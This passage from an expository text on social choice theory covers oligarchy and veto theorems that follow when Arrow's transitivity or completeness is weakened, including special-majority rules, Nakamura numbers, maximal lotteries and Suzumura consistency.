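Suppose persons 1 and 2 belong to the oligarchy, and a third voter, person 3, may or may not. Person 1 prefers x to y, and persons 2 and 3 prefer y to x. Persons 1 and 2 each have a veto, so society is indifferent. Now let person 3 switch to x. Since x was tied with y and has gained support, positive responsiveness requires x to win. But person 2 still prefers y and still has a veto, so the tie remains. An oligarchy with two or more members is therefore impossible.

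The theorem needs a third voter because someone has to change sides while two vetoers remain opposed. With only two voters, Sen's rule satisfies positive responsiveness. If they disagree about x and y, there is a tie, and if the supporter of y then becomes indifferent, x is Pareto-superior and wins. Sen's rule is the same as majority voting with two voters, since under both rules x wins exactly when someone prefers it and nobody prefers y.

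A dictatorship can satisfy positive responsiveness with any number of voters. Suppose society follows person 1's preference, then person 2's when person 1 is indifferent, then person 3's when both are indifferent, and so on. Two options tie only when everyone is indifferent between them, and any change of preference then breaks the tie. The theorem therefore concludes that there is a dictator, rather than that its conditions contradict each other.

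How much this result counts against oligarchy depends on how reasonable positive responsiveness is. Douglas Blair, Georges Bordes, Jerry Kelly and Kotaro Suzumura, in a 1976 paper reprinted in Suzumura's *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures* (2007), concede that the condition is "quite strong". A committee of nine that requires six votes for a strict preference violates it, though few people would call such a committee unresponsive. If four members support x and five support y, the result is a tie, and it is still a tie if one member switches to x and makes the count five to four.

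Oligarchies of two or more fail a much milder test, however. Suppose an option only has to win when everyone except one person prefers it. A rule with a vetoer violates even this condition, because the one dissenter may be the vetoer. Since Gibbard's theorem guarantees at least one vetoer, no rule with a complete and quasi-transitive social relation can satisfy it together with universal domain, the Pareto principle and pairwise independence. The case against oligarchy therefore does not depend on requiring a single vote to break every tie. (Mas-Colell and Sonnenschein proved a companion result for acyclic relations, in which positive responsiveness leads to a vetoer.)

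### Indifference from limited discrimination

A common reason for accepting intransitive indifference is that a chooser may be unable to distinguish options that are close together. This supports only some of the many patterns of indifference that quasi-transitivity allows.

Ties under Sen's rule have another source, which is disagreement among voters. In the three-voter example, C tied with A because the voters disagreed, even though every voter might have thought the two options were very far apart. Which rules remain, then, if society's indifference has to look like the result of a limited ability to tell options apart?

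Semiorders and interval orders make this requirement precise. A semiorder applies the same threshold to every comparison of scores, while an interval order allows the margin of error to vary between options.

With four or more options, either requirement again implies that there is a dictator. Blair and Pollak proved this for semiorders in 1979, the same year Julian Blau published his own treatment in *Semiorders and collective choice*. Donald Brown and Robert Wilson had asserted the semiorder theorem earlier, but Brown gave no proof and Wilson's was wrong. Blair and Pollak point out that the theorem contradicts Sen's claim that Arrow's result "hinges crucially on the requirement of full transitivity".

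The result follows quickly from Gibbard's theorem. Semiorders and interval orders are both quasi-transitive, so the society must have an oligarchy. Suppose the oligarchy has two members, and consider two profiles in which person 1's ranking is the same but person 2's differs.

| | Person 1, both profiles | Person 2, interval-order profile | Person 2, semiorder profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | x | z | w |
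| Second | y | w | x |
| Third | z | x | y |
| Worst | w | y | z |

In the interval-order profile, both people prefer x to y and z to w, so society does too. They disagree about y and z and about x and w, so society is indifferent on both pairs. No set of intervals can represent this relation. If one could, the bottom of x's interval would be above the top of y's. The top of y's would be at least as high as the bottom of z's, because society is indifferent between y and z, and the bottom of z's would be above the top of w's. All of x's interval would then lie above all of w's, which would mean that society prefers x to w, but it is indifferent between them.

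In the semiorder profile, both people prefer x to y and y to z, but they disagree about where to rank w. Society therefore prefers x to y and y to z, while w ties with all three. On a scale with a fixed threshold, the score of x would exceed that of z by more than two thresholds. But w would have to be within one threshold of both x and z, so their scores could differ by at most two thresholds. Intervals of different lengths could represent this relation, with a long interval for w that overlaps the other three. The profile therefore rules out semiorders but not interval orders, so the fixed threshold is enough by itself to exclude an oligarchy of two.

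If the oligarchy has more than two members, one of them can have person 1's ranking and all the others can have person 2's. The same contradictions then follow, regardless of what people outside the oligarchy prefer. The oligarchy can therefore have only one member, who is a dictator.

This argument needs at least four options. The interval-order condition says that if x is better than y and z is better than w, then x is better than w or z is better than y. When two of the four letters stand for the same option, the condition either holds automatically or reduces to transitivity of strict preference. The same is true of the extra condition for semiorders. With three options, every complete and quasi-transitive relation is therefore a semiorder, so Sen's rule satisfies the stronger requirement at every profile. Full transitivity, by contrast, excludes such rules even with three options, because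 x can be better than y while z ties with both.

### Anything stronger than quasi-transitivity

Blair and Pollak go further and say that, in a sense, any rationality requirement stronger than quasi-transitivity implies dictatorship. A fact about partial orders helps explain why so many requirements have this effect. For any complete and quasi-transitive relation on four or five options, there are two rankings without ties that agree on exactly its strict preferences and disagree on all its tied pairs. An oligarchy of two or more can therefore produce the relation if one member has the first ranking and all the others have the second. So if a requirement forbids even one such relation, the oligarchy can have only one member.

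The argument needs a qualification when there are six options. Call them a, b, c, a′, b′ and c′. Suppose society prefers each unprimed option to the primed versions of the other two, and is indifferent between every other pair. This relation is quasi-transitive because no two strict preferences form a chain. Society can be indifferent between a and a′ only if some oligarch finds a′ at least as good as a, and the same holds for b and b′ and for c and c′.

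Under a rule where society strictly prefers one option to another only if every oligarch does, no single oligarch can account for two of these ties. An oligarch who ranked a′ at least as high as a, and b′ at least as high as b, would also have to share society's preferences for a over b′ and b over a′, and the ranking would then run in a circle from a to b′ to b to a′ and back to a. The relation therefore needs at least three oligarchs. A society that only had to avoid this pattern could still have an oligarchy of two, but that requirement is contrived, and the familiar conditions between transitivity and quasi-transitivity already exclude some relation on four options.

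Limits on the ability to tell options apart presumably affect individuals as well as society. If individual indifference may also be intransitive, strict social preference under Sen's rule can fail to be transitive. Suppose one voter prefers x to y but cannot distinguish z from either, and another prefers y to z but cannot distinguish x from either. Then x is Pareto-superior to y and y to z, so society prefers x to y and y to z, but it is indifferent between x and z because both voters are. Transitivity is restored if society prefers one option to another only when everyone strictly does.

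The oligarchy remains when individuals are allowed to have these preferences. Gibbard's theorem still applies to the profiles in which everyone has an ordering, and every combination of individual preferences about one pair occurs in some such profile. Pairwise independence therefore gives the oligarchs the same powers at all the new profiles.

### Weaker independence

All these theorems use pairwise independence to infer society's ranking of a pair in one profile from its ranking in another. Weak independence is a weaker condition. If every individual ranks x and y the same way in two profiles, society cannot strictly prefer x to y in one and y to x in the other, but it can have a strict preference in one and a tie in the other.

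Holliday and Kelley use two profiles to show why this may be reasonable. In the first, two voters rank the options ABC and the third ranks them BAC. A social preference for A over B seems justified, since A has a majority over both other options. In the second, the three voters' rankings form Condorcet's cycle: ABC, BCA and CAB. Two voters again prefer A to B, but the symmetry of the cycle gives a reason to declare all three options tied. Holliday and Kelley argue that A's advantage over B is the same in both profiles, but the standard it has to meet depends on the other options.

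Weakening independence does not help much if society must still have a complete and transitive ranking. A result in Holliday and Kelley, which builds on lemmas that Donald Campbell and Jerry Kelly published in 2000, implies that weak independence and the Pareto principle still guarantee at least one vetoer when there are four or more options. In 2015, Susumu Cato extended the impossibility to the case where society's relation is a semiorder. The same two axioms then guarantee a vetoer when there are six or more options.

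Semiorders call for more options partly because they support fewer inferences from ties. In an ordering, if x is at least as good as a, and a is better than y, then x is better than y. In a semiorder this can fail, because x may lie slightly below a and within one threshold of y. The inference does hold if a is better than some option b that is better than y. The gap between a and y then exceeds two thresholds, and x is at most one threshold below a, so x must be better than y.

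If society's preference relation need only be quasi-transitive, weak independence permits rules without a vetoer. One of Holliday and Kelley's examples uses the covering relation, which Donald Gillies introduced in 1959. Under this rule, x is better than y if a majority prefers x to y and every option that has a majority over x also has a majority over y. If every other pair counts as a tie, the relation is complete and its strict preferences are transitive.

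The rule satisfies the Pareto principle and treats all voters alike and all options alike. It also satisfies weak independence, since society can prefer x to y only if a majority does. In the first of the two profiles above, it ranks A above B even though the third voter prefers B, because no option has a majority over A. Any voter can be the lone dissenter in such a profile, so nobody has a veto. In Condorcet's profile, C has a majority over A but not over B, so A and B tie.

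## When society must only avoid cycles

If the social relation is complete and quasi-transitive, Arrow's other conditions imply an oligarchy. But a complete relation only has to be acyclic for every finite set to have a best option. Some rules that meet this weaker requirement have neither an oligarchy nor a vetoer, and a few of them are in everyday use.

### Special majorities

Many constitutions and clubs require more than a bare majority for important decisions. Under such a special-majority rule, society strictly prefers x to y if at least q of the n voters do, where q is more than half of n. If neither option has q supporters against the other, they tie. The rule satisfies universal domain, the Pareto principle and pairwise independence, and treats all voters alike and all options alike. As long as q is smaller than n, nobody has a veto, because the other voters can outvote any one dissenter.

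If q = 3 and Condorcet's profile gains a second voter who ranks the options A, B, C, then A beats B and B beats C, as under majority voting, but A and C tie. Strict social preference is not transitive, so Gibbard's oligarchy theorem does not apply, yet A is the only best option. However, C's standing depends on B, because C would tie with A for best if B withdrew.

Whether a special majority prevents cycles at every profile depends on the number of options. With m options, it does so exactly when

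q > n(m − 1)/m.

To see that this is enough, suppose that society's strict preferences form a cycle of k ≤ m options. At each step, at least q voters agree with society, so at most n − q do not. No voter can agree at every step, because their own preferences would then form a cycle. Each of the n voters must therefore fail to agree at some step, so k(n − q) ≥ n. Since k ≤ m, it follows that m(n − q) ≥ n, which rearranges to q ≤ n(m − 1)/m. A cycle is therefore impossible if q is greater than n(m − 1)/m.

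Now suppose q is at most n(m − 1)/m. Then m(n − q) is at least n, so we can split the voters into m groups of at most n − q. Suppose each group ranks the options in the same circular order but starts from a different option. One group ranks them 1, 2, 3, ..., m, another ranks them 2, 3, ..., m, 1, and so on. Only the group that starts with option 2 prefers 2 to 1, and likewise only one group reverses each other neighbouring pair. So at least q voters prefer each option to the next one in the circle, and society's preferences form a cycle. Condorcet's example is the case of three voters and three options.

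For a committee of nine, the bound gives these figures.

| Number of options | Votes needed to rule out cycles |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 or 4 | 7 |
| 5 to 8 | 8 |
| 9 or more | 9 |

With nine members and three options, requiring six votes does not prevent cycles. If three members rank the options A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A and three rank them C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by six to three. With nine options, even requiring eight votes is not enough. Members can all rank the options in the same cyclic order but each start with a different one, so that every option beats the next by eight to one. Only unanimity then prevents cycles, and it gives every member a veto. In general, with n members, requiring n − 1 votes prevents cycles exactly when there are fewer than n options.

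Packel (1980), in *Power Structure and Cardinality Restrictions for Paretian Social Choice Rules*, proves the negative half of this result without assuming any social relation. The rules he considers pick one or more winners directly from the whole set of options. If any q voters who all prefer x to y can keep y from winning, then the number of options cannot exceed (n − 1)/(n − q), which is the same bound in another form. With more options than this, the circular profile leaves no winner because, for each option, some group of q voters can exclude it. Giving up the social relation therefore does not remove the bound as long as every group of q voters keeps this power.

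A special-majority rule counts an indifferent voter as opposing the change. One variant counts only people who strictly prefer one of the two options, and requires more than a certain share of them to support the change. Ferejohn and Fishburn (1977), in *Representations of Binary Decision Rules by Generalized Decisiveness Structures*, mention it among the rules that Ferejohn had studied with David Grether. A share of (m − 1)/m again prevents cycles. In a cycle of at most m options, a voter who agrees with society at some steps must disagree at one or more others, so nobody agrees more than m − 1 times as often as they disagree. But if supporters outnumbered opponents by more than m − 1 to one at every step, the total number of agreements would be more than m − 1 times the total number of disagreements.

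### The Nakamura number

The same reasoning covers rules that give people unequal power. Ferejohn and Fishburn consider neutral rules under which society strictly prefers x to y exactly when the people who share that preference form a decisive group. They show that such a rule never produces a cycle over m options if and only if any m or fewer decisive groups have a member in common. When they do, a cycle in society's preferences would require the same cycle in that member's preferences, which is impossible because individual preferences are transitive.

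A rule's Nakamura number, named after the game theorist Kenjiro Nakamura, is the smallest number of decisive groups with no member common to all of them. Cycles are impossible exactly when there are fewer options than this number. In the committee of nine with a seven-vote rule, a decisive group can leave out at most two members, so it takes five groups for every member to be left out of at least one. The Nakamura number is therefore five, and the rule cannot produce a cycle with four or fewer options, as the table shows.

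Suppose instead that a committee has a chair with two votes and three ordinary members with one vote each. If three of the five votes are enough, the chair can win with any one member, and the three ordinary members can win together. No one belongs to all three of the following decisive groups, so a cycle can occur with three options: the chair with the first member, the chair with the second, and the three ordinary members. If a decision takes four of the five votes, the chair belongs to every decisive group and so has a veto. Because of this veto, the rule has no Nakamura number and never cycles, however many options there are. With five equal voters, the same four-vote requirement rules out cycles only up to four options.

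Donald Brown named arrangements of this kind collegial polities in the 1970s. Some people, called the collegium, belong to every decisive group, so society can never prefer x to y without their unanimous support. An oligarchy can also act alone, whereas a collegium may need help from outside, as the chair here needs two of the three ordinary members. The United Nations Security Council comes close to this pattern, since a substantive resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and fails if any of the five permanent members votes against it. Suzumura and his co-authors regard the move from oligarchies to collegial polities as a step toward democracy because people outside the collegium can decide whether a proposal succeeds, though each member of the collegium is still a vetoer.

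A rule that depends only on decisive groups in this way must have a collegium to avoid cycles when there are at least as many options as voters. If nobody belonged to every decisive group, each of the n voters would be missing from at least one. Choosing one such group for each voter would give at most n groups with no common member, so n options would be enough for a cycle. With fewer options than voters, the rule that requires n − 1 votes avoids cycles without a collegium.

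### Responsiveness and vetoes

Mas-Colell and Sonnenschein's 1972 theorem applies with as few as three options, provided there are at least four voters. If a rule satisfies universal domain, the Pareto principle, pairwise independence and positive responsiveness, and its social relation is always complete and acyclic, then someone has a veto.

By May's theorem, a positively responsive rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike must decide each pair by majority vote, and majority voting can produce Condorcet's cycle. Mas-Colell and Sonnenschein assume neither kind of equal treatment, so their theorem also covers rules that favour some people or some options.

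The theorem fails for three voters. Suppose the options are A, B and C, and B, the status quo, gets one extra vote against each alternative. In Condorcet's profile, A and B then tie at two votes each, B beats C by three to one, and C beats A by two to one, so B is a best option. Any two voters can put B above A or C over the third's objection, so nobody has a veto, and any tie breaks if one voter changes their mind.

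This rule never produces a cycle. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, then among the actual voters A would lead B by at least two votes, C would lead A by at least one, and B would at least tie C, so the leads would total at least three. Each voter adds at most one to this total, because nobody can agree with all three steps, and a voter who is indifferent on any pair adds nothing. The total could therefore reach three only if all three voters had strict preferences. But then every lead would be odd and the total would be at least five, which is more than three voters can contribute. The same argument rules out the cycle in the other direction.

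Adding a fourth voter makes a cycle possible. Suppose one voter ranks the options A, B, C, one ranks them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B by three to two despite B's bonus, B beats C by three to two because of the bonus, and C beats A by three to one.

Special-majority rules avoid the theorem because they violate positive responsiveness, which requires one person's change of mind to break a tie. Duggan (2016), in *Limits of acyclic voting*, keeps the other conditions, again with three or more options, but requires only that a tie break when roughly a third of all voters reverse their preference in the same direction. He shows that some voter must still have a veto, which makes it much harder to blame the veto on positive responsiveness.

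Duggan's condition requires hardly more responsiveness than special majority rules that avoid cycles can offer. Under the seven-vote rule for nine members, a split of three for x and six for y is a tie. If three of the six switch to x, the split becomes six to three and the tie remains. Only a fourth switch gives x the victory. In a large electorate with three options, the lowest special majority that is sure to avoid cycles is just over two thirds, and turning a tie into a win can likewise take about a third of the voters. When there are many options, Duggan can raise the number of voters who must change sides to n − 2, which makes the requirement as weak as it can logically be.

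### Vetoes when options outnumber voters

Julian Blau and Rajat Deb dropped the responsiveness requirement in 1977. *Independent, neutral, and monotonic collective choice* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga 2023) states their theorem for cases with at least as many options as individuals. Society's relation must again be complete and acyclic, and the only other axiom combines pairwise independence, neutrality and monotonicity. To see what this axiom requires, suppose society strictly prefers x to y in one profile. Suppose also that in a second profile, everyone who preferred x to y in the first prefers z to w, and anyone who prefers w to z preferred y to x in the first. Society must then strictly prefer z to w in the second profile. Any rule that meets all these conditions has a vetoer.

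If nobody has a veto, then for each person there is a profile in which society overrules that person on some pair. By the combined axiom, society must also overrule them on every other pair whenever everyone else disagrees with them. Any n − 1 people can therefore outvote the remaining one. If the n voters again rank n options in order around a circle, each starting from a different point, every option beats the next by n − 1 votes to one, so society's preferences form a cycle.

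This argument does not use the Pareto principle. A rule that always ranks all options as tied meets every condition, and everyone trivially has a veto under it because society never strictly prefers one option to another.

Neutrality carries a great deal of weight here, because it turns a veto over one pair into a veto over all. Blair and Pollak (1982), in *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules*, drop both neutrality and monotonicity and return to universal domain, pairwise independence and the Pareto principle. They count vetoes by ordered pairs. A person has a veto over the pair (x, y) if society never strictly prefers x to y when that person prefers y to x. With m options there are m(m − 1) such pairs. If there are more options than individuals, and at least four options, someone has a veto over at least

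(m − n + 1)(m − 1)

of them. As a share of all ordered pairs this is 1 − (n − 1)/m, which tends to one as options multiply. In a committee of nine with ten options, some member can veto at least 18 of the 90 ordered pairs, or a fifth. With 80 options the figure is 5,688 out of 6,320, or nine tenths.

An averaging argument yields the formula for anonymous rules. A pair (x, y) is open if society can prefer x to y over some person's objection. If the rule is anonymous, society can then do so over any one person's objection. If the options are arranged in a random circle, each is equally likely to be followed by any of the other m − 1, so a given pair (x, y) appears as neighbours in that order with probability 1/(m − 1). If more than (n − 1)(m − 1) pairs were open, a circle would contain more than n − 1 of them on average, so some circle would contain at least n.

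We can assign each voter a different open pair on that circle and choose everyone's preferences on that pair so that society overrules the voter. We can also have everyone agree with the remaining steps, of which there is at least one because m is larger than n. Each voter then disagrees with one step and agrees with another. Ferejohn and Fishburn prove that individual orderings with these comparisons exist, so society has a cycle. Therefore at most (n − 1)(m − 1) pairs can be open, and subtracting this number from m(m − 1) gives the formula. Without anonymity, the open pairs may differ from person to person and the counting is harder, but at least one person still has that many vetoes.

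No general theorem can guarantee more vetoes than this. Consider a rule for the committee of nine under which any of eight favoured options can beat any rival with eight votes, while every other option needs all nine votes to beat anything. A favoured option wins in at most eight steps of a cycle, and each of those steps lacks the support of at most one member. At least one of the nine members would then agree with every step, which is impossible. Nobody has a veto over the favoured options, but every member can stop any other option from beating anything. The rule avoids giving any member a full veto by giving up neutrality.

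### Few options and many voters

The theorems about long lists mostly don't apply to ordinary elections, which usually have far more voters than candidates. With three candidates and a million voters, requiring 666,667 votes for one candidate to beat another rules out cycles without giving any individual a veto. The required share rises to more than 90 per cent for ten options and more than 99 per cent for a hundred. Choices among possible budgets, tax schedules or distributions of income involve far more than a hundred options.

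Under a special-majority rule that is safe for m options, any group with at least 1/m of the voters can stop society from preferring x to y, because the remaining voters fall short of the threshold. With three options, a third of the voters can do this, and with a hundred options, one in a hundred can. *Acyclic choice and group veto* (1985) extends the theorems of Blau and Deb and of Blair and Pollak from individual vetoes to group vetoes, which removes the need to assume that options outnumber people.

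Amartya Sen wrote in 1995 that arbitrary power "lingers in one form or another even when transitivity is dropped" (quoted in Brandt and Harrenstein 2009, *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability*). The theorems support him when there are many options. His view seems too pessimistic for three candidates and a large electorate, because a two-thirds rule gives every voter equal power.

Such a rule is indecisive. It treats a lead of 60 per cent to 40 as a tie, which something outside the rule has to settle. If the custom is to keep the status quo, a minority of 40 per cent that favours it can prevail, while an equally large minority that wants change cannot. This inequality comes from the custom for settling ties rather than from the social relation.

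### Choosing among lotteries

When society must pick one option from a finite list, a cycle through all the options leaves it with no best choice. If society can also choose a lottery, such as one that gives A and B each with probability one half, it may have a best choice despite the cycle.

Hugo Sonnenschein proved in 1971 that continuous and convex preferences have a best element in every non-empty, closed, bounded and convex set, such as the set of all lotteries over finitely many options, even if the preferences contain cycles. Preferences are continuous if a small enough change in the probabilities never overturns a strict preference. They are convex if, whenever p and q are both better than r, every mixture of p and q is also better than r.

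In *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, Brandl and Brandt (2017) turn Arrow's impossibility into a theorem that singles out one rule. The rule compares two lotteries over the options, p and q, by drawing one option from each and one voter at random. Society prefers p to q if the voter is more likely to prefer the option from p to the option from q than the reverse. When each lottery has only one possible outcome, this is majority voting, so Condorcet's cycle remains, but a best lottery still exists.

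In Condorcet's cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the best lottery gives each option a probability of one third. Compared with choosing A for certain, this lottery is equally likely to produce C, which beats A, and B, which loses to A. Otherwise it produces A itself. The lottery therefore ties with A. By symmetry it also ties with B and C, so it ties with every other lottery.

No lottery with unequal probabilities is best. If the probabilities of A, B and C are a, b and c, the lottery is unbeaten by A only if c is at least b, by B only if a is at least c, and by C only if b is at least a. Together, these conditions require the three probabilities to be equal.

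The probabilities change when the majorities differ in size. In another example from Brandl and Brandt, 100 delegates vote on four budget proposals.

| | 25 delegates | 20 delegates | 45 delegates | 10 delegates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A | B | C | D |
| Second | B | A | A | B |
| Third | C | C | D | C |
| Worst | D | D | B | A |

A beats B by 40 votes, B beats C by 10, and C beats A by 10. The best lottery gives A and B a probability of one sixth each and C two thirds. C gets the most because each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Against A, for instance, the lottery loses by 40 votes with probability one sixth, when it picks B, and wins by 10 with probability two thirds, when it picks C, so its expected margin is zero. If the proposals are ways of dividing money, the delegates can adopt the corresponding mixture of the budgets instead of drawing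 lots.

The existence of a best lottery also follows from von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928. Imagine two players who each pick an option, where the winner's payoff is the size of the majority for the winning option. The game treats both players alike, so each has a mixed strategy that does not lose on average, whatever the other does. The probabilities in that strategy form the lottery. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) calls these lotteries "maximal lotteries" and states that there is exactly one whenever the number of voters is odd and no individual ranking has ties.

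The theorem assumes that individuals and society have preferences over lotteries that are continuous, convex and subject to a mild symmetry condition. The rule must handle a rich variety of individual preferences, satisfy Pareto optimality and a form of independence, and treat all individuals alike. With four or more options, such a rule exists only if each person prefers lottery p to lottery q exactly when, in that person's own ranking, an option drawn from p is more likely to rank above an option drawn independently from q than below it. With five or more options, the only possible rule is then the one that compares draws on behalf of a random voter.

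The restriction on individuals is severe. Anyone who ranks A above B and B above C must prefer a lottery with a two-thirds chance of A and a one-third chance of C to getting B for certain, because the lottery gives the better result two times out of three. This holds even if A is barely better than B while C would be a disaster. For people who maximise expected utility, anonymous rules of this kind exist only when each person sorts the options into two classes, good and bad. With five or more options and a sufficiently rich domain, the theorem does not cover people with more finely graded utilities.

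Preferences of the required kind can be cyclic. For example, someone might rank four options A, B, C, D from best to worst and compare C for certain, a lottery with A at 2/5 and D at 3/5, and a lottery with B at 3/5 and D at 2/5. C is better than the result of the first lottery with probability 3/5. The first lottery beats the second with probability 10/25 and loses with probability 9/25. The second lottery beats C with probability 3/5. Brandl and Brandt accept such cycles and cite experiments in which people show them. They consider the existence of a best lottery more important than transitivity.

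Their independence condition is also limited. It requires only that if everyone's preferences over all lotteries on some subset of the options stay the same, society's do too. If the condition applied to every convex set of lotteries, the result would again be an impossibility theorem.

A best lottery also settles less than a best option would. In Condorcet's cycle, if the lottery picks A, two of the three voters still prefer C to A, so the lottery can end the dispute only if the voters agree beforehand to accept the result.

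## When society may leave options unranked

A society with a complete relation has to call a pair tied whenever it prefers neither option. Without completeness, it could instead leave the pair unranked, finding neither option at least as good as the other. Robert Aumann wrote in 1962 that completeness was "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory. Duddy and Piggins (2016), in *Oligarchy and soft incompleteness*, think it is even harder to defend for a society than for an individual.

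### Ties and missing rankings

Suppose two people are choosing a public project. Person 1 prefers a library to a swimming pool, and person 2 prefers the pool. An architect then offers a slightly better library at the same cost. Both people prefer it to the original library, but person 2 still prefers the pool to either library.

If society counts the original library and the pool as tied, transitivity requires it to prefer the better library to the pool. A few extra shelves would then settle the dispute, even though people weren't disagreeing about shelves. If society instead leaves the original library and the pool unranked, transitivity doesn't require it to rank the better library against the pool, so it can leave those two unranked as well.

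Sen's Pareto extension rule gives up transitivity and treats the pool as tied with both libraries. If society accepts any exchange for something it finds at least as good, it can then exchange the better library for the pool and the pool for the original library, even though both people prefer the better library to the original. If the pool is instead unranked against both libraries, society has no such reason to make either exchange.

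### Weymark's theorem

In 1984 Weymark kept Arrow's requirement of transitivity and dropped completeness. His theorem again assumes at least three options, finitely many individuals, universal domain, the Pareto principle and pairwise independence. Under these conditions, there is exactly one oligarchy, and its members have a stronger veto than in Gibbard's theorem. If a member strictly prefers x to y, society can neither prefer y to x nor declare a tie. So when two members have opposite strict preferences over a pair, society leaves that pair unranked.

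The proof reuses the profile from the proof of Gibbard's theorem. G is a smallest decisive group, person i in G prefers x to y, everyone in G prefers x to a third option w, and only the other members of G prefer y to w. Suppose society finds y at least as good as x. Since society prefers x to w, full transitivity implies that it also prefers y to w, even if y is only tied with x. The other members of G would then be decisive without i, which is a contradiction because G was chosen as a smallest decisive group. Quasi-transitivity allows this inference only if society strictly prefers y to x, which is why Gibbard's oligarchs can produce ties.

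The two oligarchy theorems together imply Arrow's. If the social relation is both complete and transitive, both theorems apply. When two oligarchs disagree, Gibbard's theorem requires a tie, but Weymark's rules one out. The oligarchy therefore has only one member, who is a dictator.

If the rule is anonymous, everyone belongs to the oligarchy. Weymark uses this to characterise the strong Pareto rule, under which society finds x at least as good as y exactly when every individual does. It is the only rule that always produces a transitive relation and satisfies universal domain, pairwise independence, anonymity and the strong Pareto principle. If anyone strictly prefers y to x, that person's veto stops society from finding x at least as good as y. If nobody does, the strong Pareto principle requires society to find x at least as good as y.

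Sen's rule satisfies the same axioms, except that it is complete and quasi-transitive rather than transitive. The two rules have the same strict preferences and differ only in whether the remaining disagreements count as ties or stay unranked. The same options are therefore undominated under both, meaning that society prefers no other available option to them. Suzumura makes the general point that any relation's undominated options are exactly the options that are best once every unranked pair is counted as a tie. Dropping completeness therefore does not affect which options are undominated in a single choice.

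The strong Pareto rule also leaves many pairs unranked. Two people can rank three options without ties in 36 ways. The rule ranks every pair in only six of these profiles, leaves one pair unranked in twelve, and two or three in the other eighteen. Larger oligarchies leave more pairs unranked, just as they produce more ties under Gibbard's theorem.

If social relations need not be complete, transitivity and quasi-transitivity allow the same families of decisive groups. Bossert and Suzumura prove that, under Arrow's other axioms, these groups form a filter in both cases, and that any filter can arise from a rule with transitive social relations. Requiring completeness changes the result only for transitive relations, whose decisive groups must then form an ultrafilter, as in Arrow's theorem. Without completeness, the two conditions lead to the same result because any quasi-transitive relation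 becomes transitive when all its ties between different options are left unranked. Only strict preferences between different options remain, and these were already transitive. They have not changed, so the same groups are decisive.

### Suzumura consistency

In 1976, Suzumura proposed a condition weaker than transitivity. A relation is Suzumura consistent if no cycle of "at least as good as" judgments contains a strict preference. For example, if society prefers x to y and y to z, it may leave x and z unranked but may not declare them tied.

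For a complete relation, the condition is the same as transitivity. Suppose x is at least as good as y and y at least as good as z, but x is not at least as good as z. By completeness, z is strictly better than x, which completes a forbidden cycle.

*Consistency, Choice and Rationality* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2009) connects the condition with the "money pump". Someone whose preferences violate it can make a series of exchanges, each for something at least as good, and then pay to get the original option back. The exchanges between the pool and the two libraries follow this pattern.

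Suzumura introduced the consistency condition to determine when we can fill the gaps in an incomplete relation to get a complete and transitive ranking, without reversing any judgment or turning a strict preference into a tie. He proved that this is possible exactly when the relation is consistent.

If such a ranking exists, the original relation cannot contain a forbidden cycle, because the ranking would contain the same cycle and violate transitivity. Conversely, if the relation is consistent, we can make it transitive by adding the judgment that x is at least as good as y whenever a chain of "at least as good as" judgments leads from x to y. This preserves each strict preference for x over y, because only a chain from y back to x could undo it, and that chain would have completed a forbidden cycle. By Edward Szpilrajn's extension theorem of 1930, the resulting relation can then be extended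 to a complete ranking. With finitely many options, we can build this ranking from the top by repeatedly choosing an option that no remaining option is better than and placing it next, along with all the options tied with it.

Suzumura asked when a ranking of society's options can respect everything people agree on. If each person has an ordering, the unanimous judgments are transitive, so such a ranking always exists. It may not exist if individual indifference is intransitive. Suppose person 1 prefers z to x, person 2 prefers x to y, person 3 prefers y to z, and each is indifferent between the other pairs. Then x is Pareto-superior to y, y to z, and z to x, so no ordering can respect all three judgments.

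### Consistent rules and the size of majorities

Consistency permits more rules than transitivity, but only when there are more voters than options. In *A Characterization of Consistent Collective Choice Rules*, Bossert and Suzumura (2007) describe every rule that always produces a consistent relation and satisfies universal domain, the strong Pareto principle, anonymity and neutrality. Their version of neutrality includes pairwise independence.

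Under these axioms only vote counts matter. Suppose w people prefer x to y, l people prefer y to x, and the rest are indifferent. A rule amounts to a list of the pairs (w, l) for which society finds x at least as good as y. The strong Pareto principle puts every pair with l = 0 on the list. With m options, any other pair can be on the list only if

w > (m − 1)l.

Supporters must therefore outnumber opponents by more than m − 1 to one. The counting argument that ruled out strict cycles under special-majority rules that ignore indifferent voters also applies here. In a cycle of at most m options, voters agree with society's steps at most m − 1 times as often as they disagree. Every step on which anyone has a strict preference would have to exceed that ratio, so a cycle is possible only if everyone is indifferent at every step.

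When there are at least as many options as voters, no majority can be large enough to overrule even one opponent, and only the strong Pareto rule remains. When there are fewer options than voters, society can also use a rule that lets all but one of the voters overrule the remaining one.

Take again Condorcet's profile with a second voter who ranks the options A, B, C, and suppose that three votes to one are enough for a strict preference. Society still prefers A to B and B to C, but now leaves A and C unranked instead of tied. The relation isn't transitive, but it is consistent, and the ranking A, B, C extends it. A tie between A and C would have violated consistency.

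Consistency and acyclicity require essentially the same large majorities because an acyclic relation becomes consistent if we leave all its ties between different options unranked. Every remaining comparison between different options is then strict, so any cycle that violated consistency would be a cycle of strict preferences, which acyclicity excludes. Consistency therefore allows societies to share power as widely as acyclicity does, provided that they give up these ties.

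### When a larger group has less power

The vote-count theorem does not require that more support help an option. With seven voters and three options, the list can contain five votes to two but not six to one. Society then prefers x to y if five people prefer x and two prefer y, but leaves the pair unranked if one of the two switches to preferring x.

Bossert and Suzumura use this example to show that the usual idea of a decisive group fails under consistency or acyclicity. The five voters prevail against two opponents but not against one opponent and an indifferent voter, and they may no longer prevail if a sixth voter joins them. Bossert and Suzumura therefore ask whether a group M is decisive against a group M′, meaning society prefers x to y whenever all of M prefers x and all of M′ prefers y. Without neutrality, the answer may depend on which options x and y are.

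These powers provably cannot form a cycle. For example, suppose M is decisive against M′ for x over y, and M′ is decisive against M″ for y over z. Then M″ cannot be decisive against M for z over x, because otherwise the three groups could produce a strict cycle of social preferences.

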